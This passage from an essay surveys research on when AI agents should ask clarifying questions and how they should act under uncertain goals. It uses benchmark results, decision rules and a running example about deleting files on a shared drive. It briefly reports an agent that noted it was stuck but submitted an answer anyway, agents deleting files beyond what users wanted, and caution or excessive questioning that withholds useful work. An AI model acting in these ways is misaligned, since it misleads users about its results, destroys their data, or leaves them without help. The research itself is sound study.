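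Rao and Daumé trained neural networks to estimate how likely each reply to a question was and how much it would improve the post, then ranked questions by the expected improvement. Their ranking agreed with experts' choices better than simpler methods did. The experts often disagreed about which question was best, although they usually found each other's choices acceptable. The system only chose among questions, so it did not decide whether asking was worthwhile.

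Later researchers trained language models to write the questions themselves. *STaR-GATE* (2024) describes an early method, which favours questions that lead to better responses later in the conversation. *Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) explains why ordinary training may discourage asking. Human raters usually compare only the model's next message, and a complete answer based on a guess can look better than a question.

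Zhang and colleagues instead simulated the rest of the conversation. In a question about football, for example, one simulated user might mean soccer and another American football. Each user replied to the model's clarifying question, and training favoured the first message that led to the right answer for the most users, with ties going to a direct answer. This raised a standard measure of answer quality by about 5% compared with ordinary training, and made the model 3% more accurate at judging when to ask. The tie-break discourages pointless questions, but it doesn't adjust to how busy the user is or how serious a mistake would be.

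Deng, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Clarification in LLM Agents with Information Gain*, trained a small model to ask questions on behalf of a larger agent. They rewarded the small model according to how much the user's reply raised its estimate of the probability of the true goal. They tested it on simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline. Averaged over five agents, success rose from 23.6% to 27.3%, with 1.2 questions per task. With an untrained model, which asked 2.6 questions per task, success fell slightly from the original 23.6% to 23.0%. As the researchers allowed more questions, success rose at first but then levelled off or declined.

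This reward counts only information about the goal of the current task, which avoids some of the usual weakness of information gain. It still doesn't distinguish details that could ruin the task from details that hardly matter. Training also requires the true goal, which researchers have in simulation but companies rarely have for real customers.

Prompting can get an agent to ask for clarification without extra training. *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents* (Matsnev, 2026) prompts the model to estimate, at every step, how likely its next action is to help and how incomplete the request is. If the second estimate reaches 0.5, the model must ask. Using two estimates separates a hard task from an unclear one, since asking the user helps only with the unclear one. On two benchmarks where half the requests lacked details, the method recognised incomplete requests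 better than prompts that used a single confidence score. But across five benchmarks and five models, average task success fell from 28.6% with the simplest prompt to 27.0% with this method. Matsnev found that the model sometimes spent most of its reasoning on whether the request was complete and little on the task.

### Whether models ask about the right things

A question helps only if the agent can use the answer. *Reference Games as a Testbed for the Alignment of Model Uncertainty* (Ali, Sieker and colleagues, 2026) tested models with three grids of coloured squares and a person's description of one of them. The models had to pick the described grid or ask for clarification. Only 42% of Qwen2.5-VL-72B's questions were related to the particular ambiguity. A person then answered all of its questions, rewording the description when a question was too vague. The model's confidence on those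 items rose from 87% to 90%, but its accuracy fell from 78% to 74%. GPT-5-mini was better at choosing when to ask. Without the option to ask, it had identified 91% of grids correctly overall, but only 71% of those it asked about when it could.

Tang and colleagues tested newer models on 43 planning tasks, such as scheduling drivers and assigning nurses. A simulated staff member, modelled on the people in their study, knew facts missing from the records. Some of these facts changed the best plan, while others sounded just as important but had no effect on it. In the shared-ride task, for example, the first vehicle's 10:00 return deadline changes the best plan, but the second vehicle's 10:40 deadline does not.

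The models' first plans were impossible to carry out 5–28% of the time when they had all the facts from the start, and 58–98% of the time when they had to ask for the missing ones. Three of the four models asked questions regularly. They found 39–52% of the facts that mattered, only slightly more than the 32–41% they found of similar facts that didn't. On most of the larger tasks, this difference disappeared. GPT-6.1 Sol, which made the best first plans overall, asked roughly 11 questions per task on those tasks but found only 37% of the facts that mattered.

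The test is in one respect harder than many real conversations, because the simulated staff member answered only specific questions, such as when a particular vehicle had to return. If the agent asked whether there were any other constraints, the staff member revealed nothing. This prevents the agent from getting every fact with one question, but a real dispatcher might well answer a question that general. In the shared-drive example, the agent could ask the manager whether anybody still needs anything in the old folders, and she could answer fully in one reply.

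## At what stage of a task does clarification help most?

Clarification usually helps most before the agent has done much work that depends on it. This is a reason to ask early, but an agent often finds out what is missing only after it has started. Experiments in 2026 measured both effects on language-model agents.

### Removing information from working tasks

Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *LHAW*, created tasks with known gaps by deleting details from tasks on which agents already did reasonably well. The tasks came from three benchmarks. MCP-Atlas tests how well agents use external tools, TheAgentCompany simulates office work at a software company, and SWE-Bench Pro asks for repairs to real code. The researchers deleted four kinds of detail:

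- goals, such as the format of a report
- constraints, such as the budget for a flight
- inputs, such as which dataset to use
- context, such as which team "the team" means

A language model chose which details to alter, favouring ones that seemed important and hard to guess. Pu and colleagues then ran agents several times on each altered task and classed it as outcome-critical if every attempt failed, divergent if some succeeded but the results varied, and benign if all succeeded. They discarded alterations that had only created a different task. For example, a request for all users aged 18 to 34 still makes sense without the age range, but it is a different request.

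This left 285 altered tasks. Agents attempted them with and without a tool that let them question a simulated user who knew the deleted details. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded, and in how many attempts the agents asked a question when they had the tool.

| Benchmark | Model | Full instructions | Detail missing | Missing, but agent can ask | Attempts with a question |
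|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas | Claude Opus 4.5 | 100% | 47% | 78% | 73% |
| MCP-Atlas | GPT-5.2 | 100% | 42% | 74% | 97% |
| MCP-Atlas | Gemini 3 Flash | 93% | 44% | 65% | 50% |
| TheAgentCompany | Claude Opus 4.5 | 62% | 32% | 39% | 48% |
| TheAgentCompany | GPT-5.2 | 62% | 34% | 40% | 87% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | GPT-5.2 | 88% | 69% | 91% | 81% |
| SWE-Bench Pro | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 96% | 79% | 79% | 11% |
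| SWE-Bench Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 87% | 73% | 72% | 0% |

Across five models on MCP-Atlas, the clarification tool restored between 43% and 67% of the lost success. On SWE-Bench Pro, GPT-5.2 regained all of its lost success, while Gemini 3 Flash never asked for clarification and regained none.

The drops probably overstate the harm of an ordinary omission, because Pu and colleagues deliberately made half the MCP-Atlas tasks outcome-critical and started from tasks their reference models had already solved. On the other two benchmarks, several altered tasks could come from the same original, so the comparison with full instructions is less exact.

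Vague wording could do more harm than leaving a detail out. An agent that read "the file" often picked one confidently, but it might notice the gap and ask if the instructions didn't mention a file.

### Supplying the missing detail at different stages

In *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask Right*, Gulati, Gupta and colleagues (2026) used 84 of the LHAW tasks to isolate the effect of timing. They first measured how many actions each model needed with full instructions. In new runs, they withheld a detail and supplied it after 10, 30, 50, 70 or 90% of that number of actions, in a message such as a request for the result in CSV format. The agents could not ask for the detail. In comparison runs, agents either had it from the start or never received it. Including these, the experiment took more than 6,000 runs on four models.

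Gulati and colleagues expected an answer to lose value as more work came to depend on the missing detail. They express this as an upper bound on the value of information (VOI):

VOI_d(t) ≤ VOI_d(0) × (1 − C_d(t))

Here d is the kind of detail, t is the time when the answer arrives, and C_d(t) is the agent's commitment, which runs from 0 to 1. Suppose the agent on the shared drive has ten similar folders to clear, and the manager wants to keep the invoices in them. If learning this at the start is worth 10, then learning it after the agent has permanently deleted four folders is worth at most 6.

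The bound assumes that the agent cannot undo the work it has committed to. If it had archived those four folders, it could restore the invoices and the answer would keep most of its value. The bound would also make more sense if commitment were measured as a share of the whole task. Gulati and colleagues define it as the share of the actions so far that depend on the missing detail, so if the first action depended on that detail, commitment would already be 1 and the answer would be worthless under the bound.

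The researchers predicted that missing goals and context would matter most at the start, because they affect nearly everything the agent does. They expected missing inputs to matter for longer, because only some steps use them and the agent may find them by looking around. The table shows the share of cases in which at least one of three attempts succeeded.

| Benchmark and missing detail | Full instructions | Never supplied | 10% | 30% | 50% | 70% | 90% |
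|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MCP-Atlas, goal | 0.80 | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.50 | 0.44 | 0.39 | 0.39 |
| MCP-Atlas, input | 0.57 | 0.33 | 0.46 | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.32 | 0.25 |
| TheAgentCompany, goal | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.08 | 0.12 |
| TheAgentCompany, input | 0.29 | 0.19 | 0.23 | 0.21 | 0.25 | 0.21 | 0.21 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, goal | 0.83 | 0.46 | 0.86 | 0.81 | 0.67 | 0.81 | 0.71 |
| SWE-Bench Pro, input | 0.83 | 0.63 | 1.00 | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.79 | 0.75 |
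| SWE-Bench Pro, constraint | 0.81 | 0.56 | 0.81 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.74 | 0.68 |

The clearest result is for missing goals on MCP-Atlas, where an agent that learned the goal 10% of the way through a task did almost as well as one with full instructions. These tasks take only 6 to 20 actions, so the 10% point comes after the first or second action. In one task, the user wanted data for a spreadsheet but did not name a format, and the models chose JSON. When they learned halfway through that the user wanted CSV, two of the three models had to discard three to five actions. When they learned it 90% of the way through, all three had already finished in the wrong format.

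The paper's abstract overstates how quickly clarification loses its value. It reports that goal clarification loses nearly all its value after 10% of the run, but the table shows that about a quarter of the benefit remained at 30% and a tenth at 50%. The abstract also states that any clarification after the midpoint is worse than none. That fits the result for missing inputs on MCP-Atlas, where the success rate was 0.25 when the input was supplied at 90% of the run and 0.33 when it was never supplied. On SWE-Bench Pro, however, clarifying goals, inputs or constraints helped even at 90%, perhaps because an agent can usually rewrite code.

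On TheAgentCompany, a missing goal made no reliable difference at any stage. Agents solved only a fifth of those tasks even with full instructions, so other difficulties may have hidden the effect.

The samples are also small. The MCP-Atlas results for goals come from 18 combinations of a task and a model, of which 14, 9 and 8 succeeded at 10, 30 and 50%. The results for missing context come from even fewer cases. On SWE-Bench Pro, agents sometimes did better with a late message than with full instructions. This is probably chance, although a separate message may also be easier to notice than a phrase in a long request.

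Late clarification also wastes work. On TheAgentCompany, when clarification came 10% of the way through a run, all of the agent's earlier actions also appeared in runs with full instructions, but when it came at 90%, about 22% of them did not. On SWE-Bench Pro, the average number of actions that did not appear in the fully instructed runs rose from 0.7 to 10.4 between the same two points. Some of these actions were useful exploration, so Gulati and colleagues treat the figures as upper limits on the waste.

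The experiment measures how much a correct clarification helps when the agent receives it without asking. A real agent would first have to notice that information is missing and ask for it clearly, and a real user might take a while to reply.

### Gaps that appear only after work starts

An agent cannot ask early about a gap it has not found. *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* (Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues, 2026) tests this with 300 tasks, half of them code repairs and half database queries. Each task contains three to five gaps, such as a missing threshold, an ambiguous term or two contradictory requirements. For example, a request might ask for the number of quick pit stops in a race without defining "quick". The agent can ask a simulated colleague, who answers a question only if it is about one of the gaps. To succeed, the agent must resolve every gap in the task.

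In a test on the database tasks, Claude Opus 4.6 asked about 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database, but only 11% when it had just the written request. An agent that asked all its questions before starting would have missed most of the gaps. Trinh and colleagues designed the tasks so that gaps would emerge during the work, so the difference is probably smaller for ordinary requests. The drop was smallest for contradictions, because the request itself often contained both conflicting statements.

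These findings are compatible with the advantage of early clarification on MCP-Atlas. If the request leaves the goal unclear, the agent should ask about it immediately. It can look for other gaps by starting with steps that don't commit it to anything. On the shared drive, it could list the folders and read the access logs before asking the manager about anything it found.

The models in the original test were bad at this. The table shows how often at least one of three attempts succeeded and what share of the gaps the model asked about.

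| Tasks | Model | Full information | Agent must ask | Gaps asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Database queries | Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 61% |
| Database queries | GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 23% |
| Code repairs | Claude Opus 4.6 | 69% | 9% | 35% |
| Code repairs | GPT-5.4 | 67% | 1% | 27% |

The GPT models usually failed to detect that anything was missing and carried on with wrong assumptions. Claude Opus 4.6 more often identified a problem but didn't act on it. In 45% of what the researchers classed as its alignment failures, it wrote in its reasoning that it was stuck but submitted an answer anyway.

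Newer models do much better. In December 2026, Muse Wonder 1.0 led the ranking on Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* page with 79.7%, followed by Claude Fable 5.2 with 77.3%. GPT-5.4 scored 9.7%. The leading scores are within the 75–89% range that the models in the original test reached with full information. Claude Opus 4.6 scored 38% in the ranking, compared with 24% in the original test, so some of the apparent progress may come from changes in the testing.

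Training can make a model better at asking for clarification. Trinh and colleagues rewarded a 32-billion-parameter model for each question about information that was actually missing, and penalised irrelevant or repeated questions. The model became better at asking and solved more tasks. Training on either database queries or code repairs also helped with the other. *When to Ask, When to Answer* (2026) describes a way to train only the timing of questions. A fixed model writes both a question and an answer, and a separate component learns which of the two to send.

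### Over-asking and under-asking

Gulati and colleagues also let three models decide when to ask, in 100 sessions each on TheAgentCompany. GPT-5.2 asked in 52% of sessions, with its first question coming 43% of the way through on average. Claude Sonnet 4.5 asked in 23%, on average at the halfway point. Gemini 3 Flash never asked. The decision to ask wasn't entirely spontaneous, because the prompt included a warning that critical information might be missing and an instruction to ask for it.

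The paper's conclusion that no model asked at the best time is weak for missing goals, because the evidence for a short early window comes mainly from MCP-Atlas. These sessions took place on TheAgentCompany, where supplying the goal early did not help.

Gulati and colleagues also describe GPT-5.2 as asking too much, but asking in half of the sessions is not obviously excessive when every task lacks some information. Pu and colleagues provide better evidence because they examined the questions themselves. Among attempts that included a question, a language-model judge found over-asking in 38% for GPT-5.2 and in 8–22% for the other four models. It found under-asking in 27–31% for the two Gemini models and 21% for GPT-5.2, which suggests that a model can ask unnecessary questions and still miss necessary ones.

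How many questions a model asks also depends on what it is told about the user. Pu and colleagues told Claude Sonnet 4.5 either that the user was waiting to answer its questions or that the user was very busy and it should interrupt only to avoid a factual failure. Across 300 attempts on MCP-Atlas, it asked the waiting user 266 questions and the busy user 124. The answers raised its average score for partial progress by 25.6 points with the waiting user and 16.7 with the busy one. The 142 extra questions added 8.9 points, about half the gain from the 124 asked of the busy user.

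### Questions and interruptions in Claude Code

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) examines real-world use of Claude Code, the company's coding agent. In an analysis of 500,000 sessions, Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. On complex tasks, it also asked more often than users interrupted it. New users interrupted about 5% of turns and experienced users about 9%, where a turn is the agent's work between one user message and the next.

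Only 13% of the agent's stops were to clarify a vague or incomplete request, while 35% were to offer the user a choice between approaches. Among user interruptions, 32% were to supply missing technical context or corrections, and 5% were to change the requirements. Users who are watching the agent therefore provide some information about the objective without being asked.

Anthropic warns that Claude Code may ask unnecessary questions or ask at the wrong moments. The company also used Claude to classify the sessions, and product features such as a planning mode may affect the results. Claude Code asks more questions on harder tasks, which suggests that it has some sense of its own uncertainty but doesn't show that it asks at the right stage.

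An independent dataset, *SWE-chat* (Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues, 2026), gives a less favourable picture. It contains almost 18,000 sessions with coding agents, collected from open-source developers who agreed to publish their logs. Claude Code asked for clarification in about 3% of turns, while users interrupted it in 3.5–5.2%. Users also corrected it, rejected its work or reported a failure after about 46% of prompts. The agent stopped much less often than in Anthropic's data, which surprised Baumann and colleagues. The two groups of users differ, and early adopters who publish their logs may not be typical.

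Early questions matter more when an agent takes many actions between user messages. According to Anthropic's *Agentic coding and persistent returns to expertise* (2026), people make about 70% of the decisions about what to do, but only 20% of those about how to do it. A typical session has about four turns, and each prompt sets off around ten actions. If the agent misunderstands the goal and doesn't ask, it may take around ten actions before the user next writes. On the short MCP-Atlas tasks, most of the benefit of learning the goal would be gone by then.

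### What interruptions cost people

Even when clarification would help the agent most, asking for it may interrupt the person at a bad time. *Agentic Coding Needs Proactivity, Not Just Autonomy* (2026) cites research in which software developers interrupted on screen needed 10–15 minutes to recover when fixing bugs and 30–60 minutes when working on architecture or security. In another study it cites, with 65 participants, 90% preferred a coding assistant that took account of what they were doing, compared with 47% for one that was always active. These results concern people doing their own work, so they apply better to a manager busy with something else than to a user watching the agent.

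A limit on questions can reduce the burden on users. In *Ask Less, Ask Better*, Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026) tested eight models, including GPT-6 Astra, on customer-service tasks with simulated users. Their measure of user attention counts one unit for each question, plus up to one more if the question is hard to read and up to one more if the agent could have avoided it. People who compared conversations with the same number of questions agreed with the measure 75% of the time about which took more effort.

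Limiting agents to one to three questions cut the attention they used by 36–73%, and they kept 86–94% of their task reward. The agents would have earned some of that reward without asking anything, so they lost a larger share of the reward that came from asking. Models that asked more did not necessarily gain more. Having the agent check each proposed question against a record of the user's earlier answers saved another 13% of attention, with little loss of reward.

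The agent can also waste less time waiting if it asks while it still has other work to do. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (Wang, Liu and Wang, 2026) models an agent that can search old records for a missing detail, ask a person who is only sometimes available, or do work that doesn't depend on the answer. In one example, the records have a 50% chance of containing the detail, and the person is available half the time. Each step of delay, each notification and each answer carries a penalty of 1, and a search carries a penalty of 0.1.

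| Other work left | Expected cost of asking first | Expected cost of searching first |
|---|---|---|
| None | 3.30 | 3.10 |
| One step | 3.55 | 3.60 |

The agent should search first if it has no other work left, because it might find the detail and spare the person a question. If it still has one step of other work, it should ask immediately, since the person may answer while it works. If the person is unavailable, the agent can search in the meantime and withdraw the question if it finds the answer. The differences in this example are small, but they show why asking few questions is not always a sign of a good agent.

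When several agents rely on the same person for answers, each question can delay the others. Wang and colleagues prove that no fixed score based on each task alone can always put the questions in the best order. An urgent question may have to wait if its agent will probably find the answer in the records and another agent cannot proceed without the person.

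## How cautious should the agent be while the goal is unclear?

An agent that must act before anyone clarifies its goal should usually pick an action whose results would be acceptable under every plausible objective, unless it has reliable evidence favoring a riskier action. This often means doing more than the minimum.

Suppose the manager is on holiday and nobody will ever tell the agent whether the old project files matter. The agent is 95% sure that the files are unwanted, and it has to delete them, archive them or leave them alone.

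### Four decision rules on the shared drive

The familiar rule is to maximise expected reward. A more cautious agent maximises the worst reward it could get. Another option is to minimise the largest regret, where regret is how far the result falls short of the best one possible under the true objective. If somebody wants the files, archiving gives the best available result, 6, and deleting gives −50, so the regret of deleting is 56.

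| Action | Expected reward | Worst reward | Regret if files unwanted | Regret if files wanted | Largest regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 7 | −50 | 0 | 56 | 56 |
| Archive | 6 | 6 | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 10 | 6 | 10 |

An agent that maximises expected reward deletes the files. One that looks at the worst reward or the largest regret archives them.

The fourth rule is to take only actions that are good under every plausible objective. If "good" means best, the agent can't act, because deleting is best under one objective and archiving under the other. But the agent can archive if "good" only means better than doing nothing, since archiving is worth 6 under both.

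Doing nothing comes second at best in this table. It causes no damage, which makes it feel safe, but it frees none of the space that archiving would have freed at no risk, and its largest regret is more than twice that of archiving.

An advantage of maximizing expected reward is that it uses the evidence, whereas the worst-case and regret rules ignore probabilities. Those rules would still choose archiving if the agent were 99.9% sure that the files were unwanted, even though deleting would then be worth 9.94 and archiving 6. But the agent's probabilities may be wrong. Deleting has the higher expected reward only when the probability that the files are unwanted is above 93.3%. If the agent puts it at 95% when it should be 90%, deleting yields 2 less on average than archiving. Because a wrong deletion loses far more than a right one gains, an agent that doubts its own confidence should lean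 towards archiving.

Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, recommend minimising the worst-case loss when the agent knows which reward functions fit the evidence but not how likely each one is. When the agent is choosing a plan, that loss is regret. They observe that most existing methods instead pick an arbitrary reward function that fits the evidence and optimise it as if it were the true one, without estimating how badly this could go.

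Their approach also measures how much the agent still needs to know. The measure is the smallest achievable worst-case loss, which they call the "uninformativeness" of the evidence for the task. For the three actions on the shared drive, it is 4. If this loss is too high, the agent needs more evidence, or its principal must accept a weaker guarantee.

### When the set of objectives is too wide

A third possibility is that a colleague's scripts read the project files from their current location, in which case even archiving the files would break those scripts.

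| Action | Files unwanted | Files wanted | Files wanted where they are |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delete | 10 | −50 | −50 |
| Archive | 6 | 6 | −8 |
| Do nothing | 0 | 0 | 0 |

An agent that maximises its worst-case reward now does nothing, even if the chance of such scripts is one in a million. Minimising the largest regret works better here. The largest regret is 8 for archiving and 10 for doing nothing, so the agent still archives. But if archiving were worth −12 in the third case, an agent following this rule would also do nothing.

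A worst-case rule compares actions by how badly each could turn out under any plausible objective. If the agent counts every objective someone could imagine, every action has a disastrous worst case and the comparison doesn't help it choose. This includes doing nothing, since a drive left to fill up might stop the payroll run. The agent therefore has to exclude some objectives as implausible, which requires some idea of how likely they are.

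### Inverse reward design

The agent can decide what is plausible by asking which situations the principal had in mind when she stated the objective. *Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) treats a written reward function as evidence about what its designer wants, rather than a definition of it.

"Inverse Reward Design" gives the example of an engineer, Alice, who programs a robot to reach a target quickly and to prefer dirt paths to grass. She tests it on maps with dirt and grass. The robot later encounters lava, which Alice never considered, so her reward function has no sensible value for it. A robot that takes the function literally may drive straight through the lava.

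The method assumes that Alice tends to write reward functions that produce good behaviour in the environment she tests. Let w̃ be the weights she wrote for each type of terrain, w* the weights that express what she wants, and M̃ the test environment. The vector φ(ξ) counts how much of each terrain route ξ crosses. Then

P(w̃ | w*, M̃) ∝ exp(β E[w*ᵀφ(ξ)])

where E averages over the routes the robot would take in M̃ if it followed w̃. A larger β means a more reliable designer. By Bayes' rule,

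P(w* | w̃, M̃) ∝ P(w*) × exp(β w*ᵀφ̃) / Z̃(w*)

Here φ̃ is the average terrain count on those routes, and Z̃ adjusts for all the other reward functions Alice could have written. The test maps contain no lava, so the lava count in φ̃ is zero, and the formula multiplies whatever weight w* gives to lava by zero. The robot therefore learns a good deal about grass and dirt from Alice's reward function, but its belief about lava does not change.

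Being uncertain about the reward doesn't make a robot more cautious if it maximises expected reward, because, as Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out, that amounts to planning with the average of the possible reward weights. Suppose crossing a patch of lava is equally likely to be worth 10 or −10, and going round it is worth −4. Crossing is worth zero on average, so the robot crosses. Their robot instead draws a sample of plausible weights and picks the route with the highest worst-case reward. It goes round, because −4 is better than −10.

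They tested two versions of this. One finds the single worst set of weights for the whole route, and the other finds the worst weights separately for each step. The second is more pessimistic, because the worst case can change from one square to the next, but it worked considerably better. The robot has only a limited sample of weights, and in the first version a single set from that sample has to penalize every dangerous terrain.

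On test maps with 5% lava, the robot reliably avoided the lava when its sensors could tell the terrain types apart. It also mostly avoided lava when it had only 50 raw sensor readings and no label for lava. All the methods did worst when a classifier first sorted every square into dirt, grass or target, because the classifier sometimes labelled lava as the target.

For the shared drive, the method suggests that the agent consider what the manager had in mind when she said to free some space. If she was thinking of temporary files and duplicates, her request is good evidence about those but almost none about the old project. The agent would then need other evidence for its 95% figure, such as the age of the project's files or who last opened them.

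Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot that avoids everything unfamiliar would also avoid an unexpected pot of gold. They suggest using the robot's uncertainty to choose follow-up questions for the designer. The method also needs a starting belief that includes something close to the true objective.

### Worst cases need a reference point

The zero point of a reward function is usually arbitrary. The appendix to *Inverse Reward Design* warns that moving it by a constant can completely change what a worst-case agent does, even though this doesn't affect an agent that maximises expected reward.

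In the shared drive example, the table with three possibilities gives doing nothing a value of 0 under every objective, and the worst-case agent does nothing. If the designer had instead set archiving to 0 under every objective, deleting would be worth 4, −56 and −42, and doing nothing would be worth −6, −6 and 8. The worst values would then be −56 for deleting, 0 for archiving and −6 for doing nothing, so the agent would archive. Moving the zero point changes the agent's choice, even though the differences between the actions stay the same under every objective.

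A designer who assigns zero reward to doing nothing biases the agent towards doing nothing. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues see some merit in this, since a robot with very little idea of what its designer wants will stay where it is. In their tests, however, setting the zero at the average terrain the robot had met in training worked best. They expect the right choice to vary with the situation.

*Risk-averse Batch Active Inverse Reward Design* (2023) describes such planning as trying to find actions whose reward varies little across the plausible objectives. Low variation isn't enough by itself. Under both of the original two possibilities, archiving gives 6 and doing nothing gives 0, so neither reward varies, and the agent still needs a reason to prefer archiving.

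Minimising the largest regret avoids the problem of the zero point, because it compares each result with the best one available under the same objective. But this makes the choice depend on which actions are available. Suppose the agent in the three-way example has no permission to delete. Archiving now gives the best result in the first two cases, and its largest regret is still 8, from the third. The largest regret of doing nothing falls from 10 to 6, because deleting, which would have gained 10, is no longer part of the comparison. So the agent switches from archiving to doing nothing because it lost an option it was never going to use. This is odd, and I would not trust the rule where several actions have similar regrets. The gaps are wider in the original example, where the largest regrets are 4, 10 and 56.

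### Asking which side effects are allowed

An agent that can ask at least one question can follow a stricter rule and change only what the principal has explicitly allowed. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2018), in *Minimax-Regret Querying on Side Effects for Safe Optimality*, sort the features of the agent's surroundings into those it may change, those it must not change and those it is unsure about. The agent treats the unsure ones as forbidden until the principal answers.

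In their example, a robot has to turn off a switch on the far side of a building. The quickest route crosses a clean carpet. Other routes require opening a door or moving a box that may hold something fragile. The robot doesn't know whether the user minds any of this, and asking about every object would be tedious.

Many of the questions are unnecessary. The robot first plans its best route as if it could change anything, and this route crosses the carpet. It then supposes that the carpet is forbidden and finds the next best route, which moves a box and opens a door. It keeps forbidding combinations of the features it has found until no new features appear. None of these routes touch the other box and door, so the robot never needs to ask about them. Zhang and colleagues prove that this procedure finds every feature that could matter.

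If the robot may ask only once, about a limited number of features, it picks the question with the smallest worst-case regret, where regret is how much better it could have done by asking a different question. Suppose the agent on the shared drive can ask about one of three old folders, which would free 10, 8 and 3 units of space. If it asks about the largest, the worst case is that the manager refuses but would have allowed the second, a regret of 8. If it asks about either of the others, she might have allowed only the largest, a regret of 10, so it asks about the largest.

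This calculation doesn't use probabilities, which can be a weakness. If the manager has a 5% chance of allowing the first deletion and a 90% chance of allowing the second, asking about the first gains 0.5 on average and asking about the second gains 7.2. An agent with reasonable estimates of how likely she is to allow each deletion should use them.

Zhang and colleagues tested the method on small maps with ten randomly placed carpets. It matched an exhaustive search and took less time. They also compared it with a greedy method, which builds up the question by repeatedly choosing a route and adding all the unknown features that route would change. Their method's advantage was largest when ten carpets mattered and the robot could ask about four. The two methods did about equally well when the simulated user nearly always refused or nearly always agreed.

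Every map in that test had at least one route that avoided the carpet, but real tasks may have no plan that avoids side effects. Archiving moves files, for example, so an agent that treats every unmentioned change as forbidden cannot archive without permission. Zhang, Durfee and Singh (2020) study this case in *Querying to Find a Safe Policy under Uncertain Safety Constraints*. Their agent asks about as few side effects as possible until it either finds an acceptable plan or proves that none exists.

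### Asking for help to avoid catastrophe

Small risks become serious when an agent takes them repeatedly. An agent with a 99.9% chance of getting through each step without a catastrophe has only a 37% chance of getting through 1,000 steps, and less than 1% of getting through 5,000.

*Avoiding Catastrophe in Online Learning by Asking for Help* (Plaut, Zhu and Russell, 2024) studies how an agent could keep the total risk of catastrophe, meaning harm that nobody can repair, low while asking for help less and less often. At each step, the agent sees a situation and either acts or asks a mentor, who shows what they would do. The agent's regret is the mentor's chance of avoiding catastrophe over the whole period minus the agent's. The aim is for both regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks to approach zero as the period gets longer.

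The first result is a proof that an agent cannot, in general, avoid catastrophe while rarely asking its mentor for help. The proof uses a case where the possible situations are divided into many small regions, and the safe action in each region is set independently of the others. An agent that asks rarely never learns about most regions, so it has to guess. Each wrong guess carries only a slight risk, but together they make a catastrophe almost certain, even though the mentor would have avoided it every time.

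The positive result needs two further assumptions. One is that the mentor's way of acting belongs to a known class of policies that is simple enough to learn when mistakes are harmless. The other, which they call local generalisation, is that advice for one situation is nearly as good in a similar one:

|μ(s, πᵐ(s)) − μ(s, πᵐ(s′))| ≤ L‖s − s′‖

Here μ is the probability of avoiding catastrophe on that step, πᵐ(s) is what the mentor would do in situation s, and ‖s − s′‖ is the distance between the two situations. The constant L limits how quickly advice given in one situation can become less safe as the distance to the new situation grows.

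The agent runs an ordinary learning algorithm that proposes an action. If the mentor has already chosen that action in a similar enough situation, the agent takes it. Otherwise, it asks the mentor. The learning algorithm keeps the number of mistakes down, and asking in unfamiliar situations limits how dangerous each mistake can be.

The agent needs to achieve something besides avoiding catastrophe. In *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help*, Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues (2025) extend the guarantee to reward in environments with irreversible actions. They compare the agent's total reward with what the mentor would have earned from the same start, so an agent that ruins everything early on cannot score well by making the best of what is left. They prove that the agent's average shortfall per step and how often it asks for help both approach zero.

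These results apply to unclear goals because the agent never sees its reward and learns only from the mentor. In the 2024 paper, the same behaviour is safe under every payoff function that satisfies local generalisation. But the guarantee assumes that the mentor's policy is fixed, so it doesn't cover a principal who changes her mind.

In the 2025 paper, the number of questions the agent asks grows roughly as T^((2n+1)/(2n+2)), where T is the number of steps and n is the number of dimensions needed to describe a situation. Ignoring constants, an agent with a million steps would ask a question on about 3% of them if n is 1, 18% if n is 3 and 53% if n is 10. Plaut and colleagues say the algorithm isn't ready for practical use, but suggest that starting with existing data could substantially reduce the number of questions.

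The agent must also be able to tell when a situation is unfamiliar, which is an unsolved problem. For example, two project folders may have similar names, sizes and dates even though only one is part of an audit. If the agent's measure of similarity leaves out audit status, permission to delete one folder will look like permission to delete the other.

### What developers tell their models

Developers' written rules for deployed models address the same choice without these formulas. *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026) sets out how Anthropic wants its general-access Claude models to behave. Claude should look for the most plausible interpretation of what its principals want, and read requests "neither too literally nor too liberally". For example, someone who asks for a word that means happy may want several, and someone who asks for help with the flow of an essay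 probably doesn't want its content rewritten.

Acting on the most plausible interpretation can be a mistake when being wrong would do much more harm than being right would do good. If the agent on the shared drive were only 60% sure that the files were unwanted, this would still be the most plausible reading, but deleting them would have an expected value of −14. Under the constitution, Claude should also consider the principal's deeper goals and unstated standards, which offers some protection against this mistake. When Claude is fixing one bug and notices others, it should point them out but not necessarily fix them. By analogy, an agent that finds the old project while freeing space should at least mention it before deleting it.

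Askell and colleagues also write that unhelpfulness is "never trivially 'safe'" and treat excessive caution as a real harm. Doing nothing likewise has a regret of 10 in the regret table. They generally prefer judgement to fixed rules, but accept that clear rules make sense when errors are severe enough to make predictability critical. Permanent deletion is a natural candidate for such a rule.

The October 2025 version of the Model Spec (OpenAI, 2025) separates misunderstanding a task from carrying it out badly. In its example of a misunderstanding, which is similar to the shared drive case, a user asks the assistant to clean up a desktop and it deletes all the files. To prevent this, the assistant should work out which actions are sensitive to its assumptions about what the user wants, and ask clarifying questions as appropriate. The remedies for errors in execution include controlling side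 effects and staying within bounds.

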